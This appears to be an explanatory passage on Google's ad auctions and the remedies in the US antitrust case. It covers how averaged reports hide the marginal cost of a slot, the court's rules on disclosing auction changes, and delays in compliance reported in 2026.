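An advertiser deciding whether to move one slot needs to know the clicks and cost it would have there. Google's reports combine the results for its own ads across many searches, and these averages can hide whether a move would be profitable. If A spends an hour in slot 1, with 200 clicks at $4 each, and an hour in slot 2, with 100 clicks at $2 each, it pays an average of $3.33 a click. An advertiser in A's place that values a click at $5 would pay less than that on average in both slots, but it would earn $300 an hour in slot 2 and only $200 in slot 1, because the 100 extra clicks in slot 1 cost $6 each.

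The plaintiffs asked for separate data on every ad shown, including ads that nobody clicked. The court refused. It accepted that advertisers would benefit from more data but saw no convincing evidence that this would increase competition between search engines. Even these records would have covered only the advertiser's own ads, not the bids and quality scores of its neighbours, which determine what it would pay if it moved to another position.

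The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) did order Google to disclose important changes to its auctions. Google had objected that reporting every change could mean thousands of disclosures a year, so it must report only changes that meet certain criteria, which the plaintiffs are to propose with advice from a committee of technical experts. Google does not have to report experiments, which it generally runs on a fraction of its ad traffic, but it must disclose any change that results from them. During an experiment, different rules can therefore apply to the same bid from one search to the next without the advertiser knowing.

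These reports have been slow to arrive. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the plaintiffs were still waiting on May 4 for the full committee to be in place so that it could request auction data and algorithms from Google. They had also not yet signed an agreement with Google on access to source code. In August, according to a later filing from the US Department of Justice (2026), Google and the plaintiffs were still discussing legal protection for the committee's members and staff.

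A list of rule changes would help advertisers understand why their costs had risen. To test whether current bids are locally stable, outsiders would also need the competing bids, the quality scores and each advertiser's value or target. Google has the bids and quality scores. For advertisers that use its automated bidding, it also has their targets and its own predictions of what their clicks are worth, so it could run the test.
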